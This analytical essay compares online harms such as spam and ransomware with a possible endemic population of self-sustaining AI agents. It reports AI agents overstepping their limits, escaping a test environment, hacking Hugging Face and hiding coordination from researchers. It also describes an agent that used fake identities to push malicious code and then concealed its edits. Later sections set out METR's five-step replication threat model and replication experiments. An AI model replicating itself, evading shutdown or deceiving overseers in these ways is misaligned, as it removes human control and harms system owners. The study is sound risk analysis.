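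Governments require seat belts, punish drunk drivers and set safety standards for cars, and driving a given distance is far safer than it was in 1972. But they tolerate the road deaths that remain. Much lower speed limits would save many more lives, but nearly everyone would spend longer travelling. Sweden is a partial exception. In 1997 its parliament adopted the goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries, and annual deaths have since more than halved.

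### Slovic: dread matters more than the number of deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for such differences in *Perception of risk* (1987), which summarised about ten years of research. In one study, he and his colleagues asked three groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of a business and professional club. They asked 15 risk experts to do the same.

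The experts' rankings closely followed expected annual deaths. The experts ranked nuclear power 20th, while the League members and students ranked it first. Non-experts could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, so these groups were also judging risk by something other than deaths.

To find out what, the researchers had people rate each hazard on a series of scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new and whether it could kill many at once. A larger study covered 81 hazards and 18 such characteristics. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a method that reduces overlapping ratings to a few underlying scores. Two scores captured most of the pattern:

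- *Dread* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and whose risks fall on people who don't get the benefits.
- *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic calls unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Dread predicted these views better than expected deaths did. Unfamiliarity mattered less than dread, and it wears off. It may therefore help explain early alarm about a new harm, such as spam in the 1990s or self-sustaining AI agents now, better than it explains how people treat that harm decades later.

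The results also help to explain why people tolerate road deaths. All four groups ranked motor vehicles among the five greatest risks, so people know that they are dangerous. But drivers feel in control and choose to drive, and crashes usually kill only one or two people at a time. People living near a nuclear reactor have no control over a hijacked plane heading for it and did not choose that risk, and the crash could kill many of them at once.

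The research is a limited guide to politics. The groups were not a representative sample of Americans, and the analysis compared average ratings, which hide disagreement between individuals. It also measured what people wanted, but an organised industry can block such demands for years, as the airlines did.

### Five conditions and their counter-examples

These cases suggest five conditions that might lead a society to refuse a harm. Each has at least one important exception.

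- *Visible victims.* Italian politicians came under pressure once viewers could see one family's suffering. But the public almost never sees the children in abuse images, and governments refuse that harm anyway.
- *Bodily harm.* The threat to patients is a main reason why Britain wants to ban hospitals from paying ransoms. Yet road crashes kill on a far larger scale, and a passenger's death in 1971 did not persuade TWA to change its procedures.
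- *An identifiable party able to prevent it.* Airlines controlled who boarded their planes, so the FAA knew whom to give orders to. Banks and card networks have similar control over card payments, but they are content to keep fraud at a steady share of sales.
- *A workable choke point.* A hijacker had to pass through a gate before he could board. Abuse images have no comparable bottleneck, because offenders can switch services, but governments refuse them all the same. Spam did have one, in the few banks that handled its payments, and most governments still left the problem to private companies.
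- *A cost of prevention that falls on few.* Lower speed limits would affect almost every driver, while image matching is mainly a cost to the companies that run it. But a small group can organise more easily to resist a cost, as the airlines did when they fought the ticket tax. Screening later inconvenienced every passenger, and people kept flying.

A choke point seems to affect whether a country succeeds in stopping a harm more than whether it decides to try. The United States and Italy both decided that a form of hostage-taking had to stop. American officials could enforce that decision at a few hundred airports, and hijackings fell almost at once. Italy had no similar choke point for kidnapping, since kidnappers could seize someone on any street, and the crime took years to fade.

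### Scores for five online harms

The scores in the table below are judgements based on the evidence about each harm, not measurements. A harm gets 2 points if it clearly meets a condition, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it does not.

| | Spam | Robocalls | Card fraud | Ransomware against firms | Ransomware against hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bodily harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
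| Identifiable party able to prevent it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Workable choke point | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of prevention falls on few | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Card fraud gets only 1 for cost because stricter checks also turn away honest shoppers. Both kinds of ransomware get 0 for cost because every organisation has to pay for its own backups and security. They get 1 for having a choke point because governments can restrict ransom payments but can't easily stop a victim from paying through a foreign subsidiary.

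The total predicts government responses poorly. Hospitals score highest, as expected, but spam and card fraud score higher than ransomware against firms. Yet governments put much more effort into fighting ransomware, through sanctions, server takedowns and reporting duties.

The scores fit better when only the first two conditions are counted. Ransomware against hospitals then scores 4 points, ransomware against firms and robocalls score 1 each, and spam and card fraud score 0, which roughly matches how hard governments have tried to end each harm. On the other three conditions alone, spam and card fraud score 5 each and the two kinds of ransomware only 2 each, although governments tolerate spam and card fraud more.

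Some harms may be tolerated because whoever could prevent them can usually manage them too. Mail providers hide spam and banks refund stolen money, so most users have little to complain about and the companies have no reason to pay for more prevention. Airlines managed hijackings similarly, by obeying the hijackers and getting the passengers home. This approach failed when hijackers threatened a disaster that obedience might not prevent.

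Five harms are too few to establish a rule, particularly when whoever assigns the scores already knows how governments responded. Bodily harm is also too broad a condition, because road deaths would get the full 2 points for it and yet are tolerated. Slovic's idea of dread fits the cases better. A driver has some control over the risk and chooses to take it, while a patient whose operation is cancelled because of ransomware has no control over the hospital's security. One attack can also affect thousands of patients at once.

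## 2024 to December 2026: Whether AI agents could sustain themselves as malware does

People run spam, card fraud and ransomware schemes. Police can sometimes arrest them, and banks can sometimes cut off their income. A self-sustaining AI agent would get its own money and computing power and copy itself, with no owner for police to arrest. Nobody appears to have found one outside a laboratory, but in 2026 researchers showed that AI programs can break into poorly protected computers and run copies of themselves there.

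### What counts as self-sustaining

Several things that already exist resemble such an agent but lack part of the definition.

- *A scammer's AI tool* may work without supervision, but somebody chose its purpose and keeps it running. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a program called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a badly secured server. It compared software before and after each new patch to find the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it. It still depended on its operator's server.
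- *A company's agent that misbehaves during a test* runs on computers that the company can switch off. SecurityWeek reports an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic told three copies of its Claude model to rewrite the same program in different languages. They attacked one another with self-replicating malware, but on machines that Anthropic had set up.
- *An ordinary computer worm* steals computing power, copies itself and can go on spreading after its author loses interest. But it can attack only the flaws that its author chose in advance, so patching those flaws has been enough to interrupt it, as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

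The most serious incident of 2026 came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agents had coordinated through a message board that they set up inside OpenAI's systems without its researchers knowing. The agents were not self-sustaining, because OpenAI supplied their models and computing power and could end the test.

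### METR's threat model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described in November 2024 how a self-sustaining population could arise. Its threat model has roughly five steps:

1. *Obtain a model.* Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that it needs in order to run, or a developer publishes them for anyone to download.
2. *Earn money.* Agents commit fraud or do paid work online. A 5% share of what Americans reported losing to business email compromise in 2024, for example, would bring in $140 million a year.
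3. *Get computing power.* They rent it under a false identity or break into other people's machines.
4. *Copy.* They install the model on the new machines and start it.
5. *Avoid shutdown.* They spread the copies over many places and hide them, so that no single raid stops them all.

METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to AI agents sustaining themselves on a large scale, but they disagreed about whether it would happen. Finding no decisive barrier means that each obstacle has a plausible way around it, but an agent that needs every workaround to succeed can still fail. If it had an 80% chance of completing each of the five steps, it would complete all five only about a third of the time.

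Competition is one reason to doubt that such agents would multiply. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 online essay, imagines an agent that uses a freely available model and earns slightly more than its computing costs. People would then have a strong incentive to launch huge numbers of them, many without legal or ethical limits. The essay puts the chance of something vaguely like this happening in the next few years at about 35%, which is one person's guess. A reader replied that companies would run the same model more cheaply, because they buy computing power and electricity in bulk, and would undercut any agent working for itself. Criminal gangs could do the same in illegal markets.

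The reply is persuasive for agents that rent their computing power but weaker for agents that steal it. The owners of the hijacked machines pay for the electricity, so each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing.

### Copying a few text files

An agent may not need to take a model with it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, another essay from 2026, is about agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes of text. The agent sends its questions to a model running elsewhere, usually at a company that charges for access.

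To copy itself, such an agent has to open an account with a hosting company, start a server, upload its text files and install OpenClaw. According to the essay, current models can easily do all of this. Some hosts offer small servers for free. Moving a model's weights is much harder to hide. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, puts the transfer at 100 gigabytes for each newly hacked computer. That is two million times the size of the text files.

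The company that provides an agent's model can cut the agent off. Every copy needs a provider, and few companies offer models good enough to run an agent for long, so providers are a choke point, much as three banks once were for spam-advertised drugs. Hosting companies can also delete the agent's servers, and payment firms can freeze its money.

*Personality Self-Replicators* discusses all of these measures and predicts that they will only partly work. An agent can disguise its requests, change providers or take payment in cryptocurrency. It could also buy stolen access to models. TechRadar reports that underground shops already resell such access, and that thieves have run up more than $100,000 a day in charges on victims' accounts.

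An agent could also switch to a model with public weights, which no provider can withdraw. But it would then have to find hardware that can run the model, and its copies would no longer be tiny. This makes it hard for an agent to be both easy to copy and independent of suppliers. How long that remains true depends on how well small models perform, which several groups have tested.

### What agents have managed in tests

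RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits replication into 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company's systems, installing them on new machines and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of these tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

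The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, says that models' success rate in AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. At that time there was no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being told to.

RepliBench tests individual tasks separately and uses simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible, so the 60% figure is not the chance that a model could replicate in the real world. AISI says a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but it does not claim that a model that passes them all could.

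Palisade Research, a laboratory in California, tested more of the sequence at once by telling agents to break into a computer, install a model there and start it as a new agent. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, an agent based on Qwen, a model with public weights, moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy in each. Police would have needed help from four governments to remove them.

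Agents based on Claude and GPT could not reach their own weights, so they installed copies of a different model, Qwen. The target computers also had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected agents to do worse in a company with even moderate monitoring.

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a worm that uses a public AI model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They did not tell the worm how to attack each machine. When it takes over a computer with such a chip, it installs the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to that computer. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices.

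| Average result per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that the worm took control of | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines that it copied itself to | 20.4 | 62% |

The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. Patching had been the standard remedy for worms, but a worm that can use a new flaw within days may reach many machines before their owners install the patch.

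But the researchers had put a common weakness on every machine, so the 62% is weak evidence of how far the worm would spread through an ordinary company. They also gave it no means of hiding, which would have made it easier to catch than a criminal's version. Clark (2026) announced in the newsletter *Import AI 467* that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here". The prototype did sustain itself using the machines it captured, but only on a network built for it.

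### Small models on cheap devices

Few household devices have a powerful graphics processor, which would limit where such a worm could run. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, think this limit may soon matter less. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they tested whether AI models could spread across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Cybernews reports in *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* that 15 TV boxes working together could run a fairly large model, though slowly.

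Small models could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger model with public weights, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security measures for that test and that they did not show replication through commercial data centres.

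Zhou and Freeman extrapolated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A model that reached this level would have passed only the simplified test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about public weights, because it sells access to its own models and competes with companies that publish theirs. But its results agree with those of Palisade and of the Toronto and Cambridge researchers behind the June worm.

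### No confirmed case in the wild

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a self-sustaining AI agent outside a test. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of no one who had released malware that copies its own language model. That autumn, *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo*, on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, still described AI worms as experiments that nobody had observed in the field. The nearest cases, such as exploit_agent, had human operators.

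The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no such agent exists. Companies and researchers watch closely for new malware, so they would be likely to notice a fast-spreading worm. A quiet agent that paid its bills would be much easier to overlook, because it would look like any other small web service that uses a language model. People have let agents try to earn enough to cover their own costs through online jobs, prediction markets and new cryptocurrencies. *Personality Self-Replicators* says that some succeed, but that telling real earnings from hype is very difficult. One reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicted that the first AI worm to self-replicate in the wild would appear by July 2027.

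### When a population would become endemic

One agent that survived for a month would not be an endemic harm. Endemicity depends on whether a population replaces the copies it loses. If each copy makes b new copies a month on average, and people remove a share d of all copies, then

next month's number = this month's number × (1 + b − d)

When b exceeds d by 0.10, the population grows by 10% a month and is about 3.1 times as large after a year. When d exceeds b by 0.10, it shrinks to about 28% of its original size over the same period. With fixed rates, the population holds steady only if b and d are exactly equal, which is very unlikely. For it to stay at a steady level, something must slow its growth as numbers rise.

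A shortage of vulnerable machines could stop the population of agents from growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents can break into 100,000 machines, that each machine can hold only one copy, and that owners remove 10% of copies a month. While nearly all the machines are free, each copy makes 0.20 new ones a month, so the population grows by 10% a month. Once half the machines have a copy, half of the attempts fail because the machine already has one. Each copy then makes only 0.10 new ones a month, which replaces the losses, and the population settles at 50,000.

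| Copies removed each month | Steady population |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 |
| 15% | 25,000 |
| 20% or more | 0 |

This same balance keeps an infection endemic. In both cases, a better response lowers the steady level, and a good enough one reduces it to zero.

Other limits could have a similar effect. Agents that fund themselves through fraud would compete for the same victims, and those that rent computing power could not expand once they stopped making a profit. Owners and security companies would also try harder to remove agents as the damage grew.

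A population that doubled quickly would soon reach these limits. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days on cheap devices. Even doubling once a week, a single copy would become more than 100,000 copies in 17 weeks if nothing stopped it. There may be plenty of machines to infect, since Cybernews reports that one botnet, Kimwolf, included more than 1.8 million Android devices.

The steady level might not last long. Copies whose files change in ways that help them spread would become more common, and a better public model could give every agent new ways to break into devices. Patches and more secure devices would make spreading harder. Much would also depend on how quickly owners removed infected devices, and someone whose hijacked TV box still plays films has little reason to replace it.

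## Would societies absorb self-sustaining AI agents?

A stable population of AI agents on hijacked devices would be endemic even if everyone objected to it. Societies would have absorbed it only once banks, insurers and governments gave up trying to remove it. Some people who expect such agents think societies could live with them. Others think the damage would keep growing, or that learning to live with the agents would be a mistake.

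### Many agents, modest losses

Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July 2026, comes close to predicting that rogue AIs will become an endemic harm. In a post quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), he writes that a few may already exist and that in a few years "there will be many of them". He thinks relying only on stopping escapes or on training AI systems to behave is wishful thinking. He wants people to estimate how many rogue AIs there will be and what resources they might command, and to work out how to detect and manage them. He expects the outcome to be far less catastrophic than people predict. One reason, according to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, is that rogue systems would have to compete for resources with better-behaved ones.

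AI agents that must support themselves financially seem to struggle. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* (2026) describes iLands, a platform where agents must pay for their own computing. By September, 173 of them had run out of money and gone dormant. Another agent offered a Long Island newspaper a 700-word article for $75. At the end of the month, its log showed no earnings and enough money for five more days. The company says it had more than 89,000 agents in early October, so the failures may be a small share, but that figure doesn't show how many of the others cover their costs.

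Agents that steal computing power avoid these bills but may not get much of it. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's October study of cheap household devices. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 high-end graphics processors. Large AI companies have many thousands of these chips, so defenders could run far more capable models than the agents.

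The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself. In a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they propose identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defences against each. They also argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods, and that making money from a break-in is harder than breaking in. If so, a self-sustaining agent that broke into a company's network would still face the harder task of selling the data or collecting a ransom.

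Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible. They want urgent action and do not recommend tolerating self-sustaining agents. They also call for better defences and ways to limit the damage, because nothing an AI company does to control its own agents will stop criminals who use another model. Companies already use defences and damage limitation to deal with spam and ransomware.

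The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* notes that security professionals have compared the 2026 incidents with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in November 1988. It disabled several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators fixed the flaws it used, and within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had funded a centre to coordinate responses to future attacks. People kept using the internet even though new worms continued to appear.

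Societies could respond to self-sustaining agents in a similar way. If model providers, cloud companies and banks blocked most of them and insurers spread the remaining losses, most people would notice the agents about as often as they notice spam.

### Why the losses might keep growing

The blogger who quoted Achiam disagrees, arguing that rogue agents could gain real power over people by seizing the software behind banks, electricity grids, hospitals and air traffic control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within a year a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

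Filters and insurance work best when attacks resemble earlier ones, but agents can change tactics without waiting for a programmer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes tests of models' hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

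Agents may also improve without a better model. In Anthropic's device tests, a small model set up an AI model on new hardware 45% of the time. When each generation passed notes to the next, the rate rose to 61–84%.

Cooperation could make agents more dangerous still. About 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together on the July attack on Hugging Face, and agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. But they ran on one company's computers and were all trying to beat the same kind of test. Ownerless agents might instead compete for resources, as one reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* expects. The most important disagreement between those who expect limited losses and those who don't is probably whether such agents would mostly cooperate or compete.

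Insurers can cover many separate losses more easily than one shared disaster. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to AI agents.

| | Losses independent | All firms hit together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Typical year | $80 million to $120 million | $0 |
| Worst year in a century | About $125 million | $10 billion |

An insurer that collected $130 million a year could pay the independent losses almost every year, but it would need 77 years of premiums to pay for the shared disaster. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

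Some critics regard warnings like Amodei's as advertising. The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of AI taking over the world makes the software seem magically powerful. Her argument is a reason to discount an executive's forecast, but not the outside investigators' account of what OpenAI's agents did. Experts are also divided. In a survey of 111 current and former officials, military officers and academics, 33% expected that AI could begin to act beyond human control within ten years. One of the two institutes behind the survey, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

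### When tolerance is the danger

Losses might instead stay small for years, which some people would find more worrying because nobody would have much reason to look closely. The argument combines several steps:

1. Agents survive on badly secured devices and do little damage.
2. Defenders remove the clumsy ones, so the rest are better at hiding.
3. Firms refund or insure the losses and stop investigating them.
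4. Somebody publishes a better model, and the surviving agents switch to it.
5. Losses rise, but by then the copies are in many countries and nobody knows how many there are.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, wrote that future swarms could cover their tracks better and that AI companies could hide such problems, so she was not sure another warning as clear would come before it was too late. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication* raises a similar doubt about whether convincing warnings will come in time.

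A better model might also increase what agents can do more than it increases their number. In the earlier example of 100,000 vulnerable machines, doubling the rate at which agents copy themselves raises the steady population only from 50,000 to 75,000. A security company that counted infected machines would report a 50% increase, no matter how much more capable each agent had become.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players shut down a dangerous AI by unplugging servers around the world. Securing everything took them months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that the AI would eventually win. The exercise assumed a superintelligent AI, so it is weak evidence about agents on cheap TV boxes. But it shows why leaving a few copies behind could matter much more than leaving a few spammers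 in business.

People can also become used to a danger without deciding to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, so they came to treat the damage as acceptable.

Societies can absorb a problem and still monitor it, though. Health agencies track influenza every year without expecting to end it, and Achiam wants someone to track rogue AIs. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the agents' misbehaviour in 2026 became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

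The companies' own record is less reassuring. A former OpenAI safety employee writes in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that Anthropic and Meta did not notice their agents' break-ins until OpenAI's became public. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 changes to a German wiki before outside researchers revealed the edits in September. The companies had a much better chance of noticing their own agents than the owner of an infected TV box would.

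### Compared with spam and ransomware

| | Spam | Ransomware | Self-sustaining AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mail providers and their users | Victims, insurers and people who depend on the victims | Fraud victims and owners of hijacked machines or accounts |
| Who can filter | A few large mail providers | Each organisation, for itself | Banks, cloud companies and model providers |
| Choke point | Banks that process sales | Ransom payments, in part | Model access and rented computers, unless agents steal both |
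| Safe haven | Useful to senders | Russia, for many gangs | Any place where nobody removes the copies |
| Who can be punished | Senders, if found | Mostly members who travel or live abroad | Whoever launched the agent, if anyone did |
| Can victims bargain? | No | Yes | Perhaps with one copy |

The agents' costs could be hard to see because they would be spread in small amounts across many people. In summer 2026, researchers at Symantec, a security company, used a decoy AI service to obtain a criminal agent's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. It ran on other people's AI services, so the victims paid for its planning. This also makes it harder to stop such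 agents by cutting off their access to models, because a provider that looks for the attacker's account finds only the victim's. This agent had human operators, but one without an owner could use the same method.

Harmful AI agents would be harder to filter than spam. A mail provider loses little by blocking spam because few people want it. But many bank customers want an AI agent to handle their accounts, and a harmful agent with a stolen password may behave much like a helpful one.

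Cutting off payments would help only against some agents. Card networks could close the accounts of agents that sell things, but an agent that runs on stolen computing power may need very little money.

A safe haven protects a gang's members from arrest, but an ownerless agent has no members, so police would have to find and clean every machine that holds a copy. A government could protect a data centre full of agents, but the agents might be just as safe on thousands of neglected devices in countries that cooperate with the police.

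Fines and prison also could not deter the agent, though courts could still punish people who launch agents. Techdirt calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, and Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company a reason to control its own agents, but would be much harder to apply to an agent that runs a public model on stolen machines.

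An agent that trades under one name might keep a deal to protect its reputation, as many ransomware gangs do, but the deal would not bind its copies.

### What the five conditions predict

As long as self-sustaining AI agents mainly steal money and computing power, they would have few visible victims and cause no bodily harm. They would get 0 of the 4 points on the two conditions that best matched government responses to online harms, the same as spam and card fraud, which suggests that societies would absorb them. If the agents shut down hospitals, they would get all 4 points, like ransomware against hospitals, and governments would probably try much harder to remove them.

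The other three conditions give a mixed result. Model providers and device makers could each prevent some of the harm, but not all of it. There is a choke point for agents that rent their models and computers, but hardly any for agents that steal them. The cost of securing cheap devices would fall on a limited number of manufacturers, but many of them sell unbranded products and would be hard to regulate.

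Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public response to the incidents of 2026 as "fierce". The five conditions would have predicted little reaction, since the incidents had few visible victims and injured nobody. Slovic's idea of dread explains the response better, because the agents seemed hard to control and potentially catastrophic.

### Companies and officials try to slow AI down

According to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026), OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September over safety concerns. OpenAI also paused some of its training. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and major AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews.

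These steps suggest that at least some institutions did not accept the incidents as normal. But the accord is voluntary, President Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation, and Pointer thought none of the bills in Congress was likely to advance soon. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants stricter rules and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors or governments could enforce.

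Some of the incidents were already starting to sound routine. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that OpenAI's chief executive expected none of the coming disclosures to be as severe as those already public. That month the Chinese company Tencent also confirmed that agents in one of its tests had browsed websites in ways the company had not planned. Such announcements could become as familiar as data-breach notices, though more disclosure may help outsiders demand changes.

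All of these measures dealt with agents that companies ran. OpenAI could stop its agents, and the FTC could investigate OpenAI. Neither option exists for an agent that nobody runs, so we can only infer how governments would treat one.

### Banks start to budget for agents

On 22 October, Axios reported that major American banks had found AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* explains that customers had let most of the agents in by giving them their passwords, which breaks many banks' rules. Some agents went further than the customer had asked, for example by phoning the bank to complain. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that most of this activity was "in no way" a cyberattack.

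Banks mostly responded by limiting access. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted automated agents, and that many banks let certain tools read an account but not move money. Banks are also spending more to prepare for breaches and to restore customers' access quickly afterwards. Richard Wurster, the head of the brokerage Charles Schwab, now expects a daily report on how many times the company has blocked an agent, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Mail providers similarly track the spam they block.

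Customers may have to bear the losses. Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation* (2026) says that people who gave an agent their password are very unlikely to recover money lost through its mistakes, because US law would treat the action as voluntary. The trading platform Robinhood also leaves the risk with the customer, although its accounts for AI agents keep the money separate, set limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If banks don't pay for an agent's mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them.

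These responses are better evidence than the training pauses of how institutions might treat ownerless agents, because a bank can block an agent without knowing who runs it. They are still weak evidence of tolerance, because the banks were dealing mainly with agents their customers wanted, and few people had lost much money. If agents that nobody wanted kept stealing, banks could demand stronger measures.

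### Insurers exclude some losses and cover others

Until recently, many insurance policies covered AI losses because they did not mention them. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard forms, available since January 2026, that let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. For policies that cover executives and professional mistakes, some insurers have gone further and sought approval to exclude every claim that results from using AI.

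Leading cyber insurers have instead added explicit cover for security failures caused by AI. But a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and some policies exclude an AI failure that affects many customers at once. Insurers would therefore absorb ordinary losses, but not necessarily those from the shared disaster in the example above.

Insurers also have to decide who counts as an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used a valid access token to delete the company's databases and backups in nine seconds. A policy that covers only attacks by an intruder might not pay for that. An ownerless agent that broke in from outside would fit such a policy better, but companies are still unsure whether an autonomous AI system meets the usual definition of a cyber attacker, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are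 adapting their policies*. Insurers also have few past claims to help them set prices.

Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Kenneally had warned a year earlier that insurers might repeat the mistakes they made with ransomware. Ransomware insurers became strict only after heavy losses, while some insurers are excluding AI before such losses occur. An exclusion gives a firm more reason to prevent harm only if the firm knows its policy has one.

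The market for covering AI losses may still grow. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) cites a Deloitte projection of up to $4.8 billion a year in premiums worldwide by 2032, about a third the size of the 2025 cyber insurance market. Much of the money would pay for ordinary errors, such as false answers from a chatbot, so the projection is weak evidence about self-sustaining agents.

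### Most Americans want AI under control

Americans were not resigned to uncontrolled AI in autumn 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from late September in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

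CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults that same month, found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. But most also thought the United States needed AI to compete, and they preferred slowing it down to stopping it altogether, which very few wanted.

These answers suggest that the public would oppose leaving self-sustaining agents alone, but the reported questions were about AI in general. They didn't cover how much people would spend, or how much inconvenience or surveillance they would accept, to remove the last few thousand agents. Strong objections also may not change what people do, since people who were annoyed by spam kept using email.
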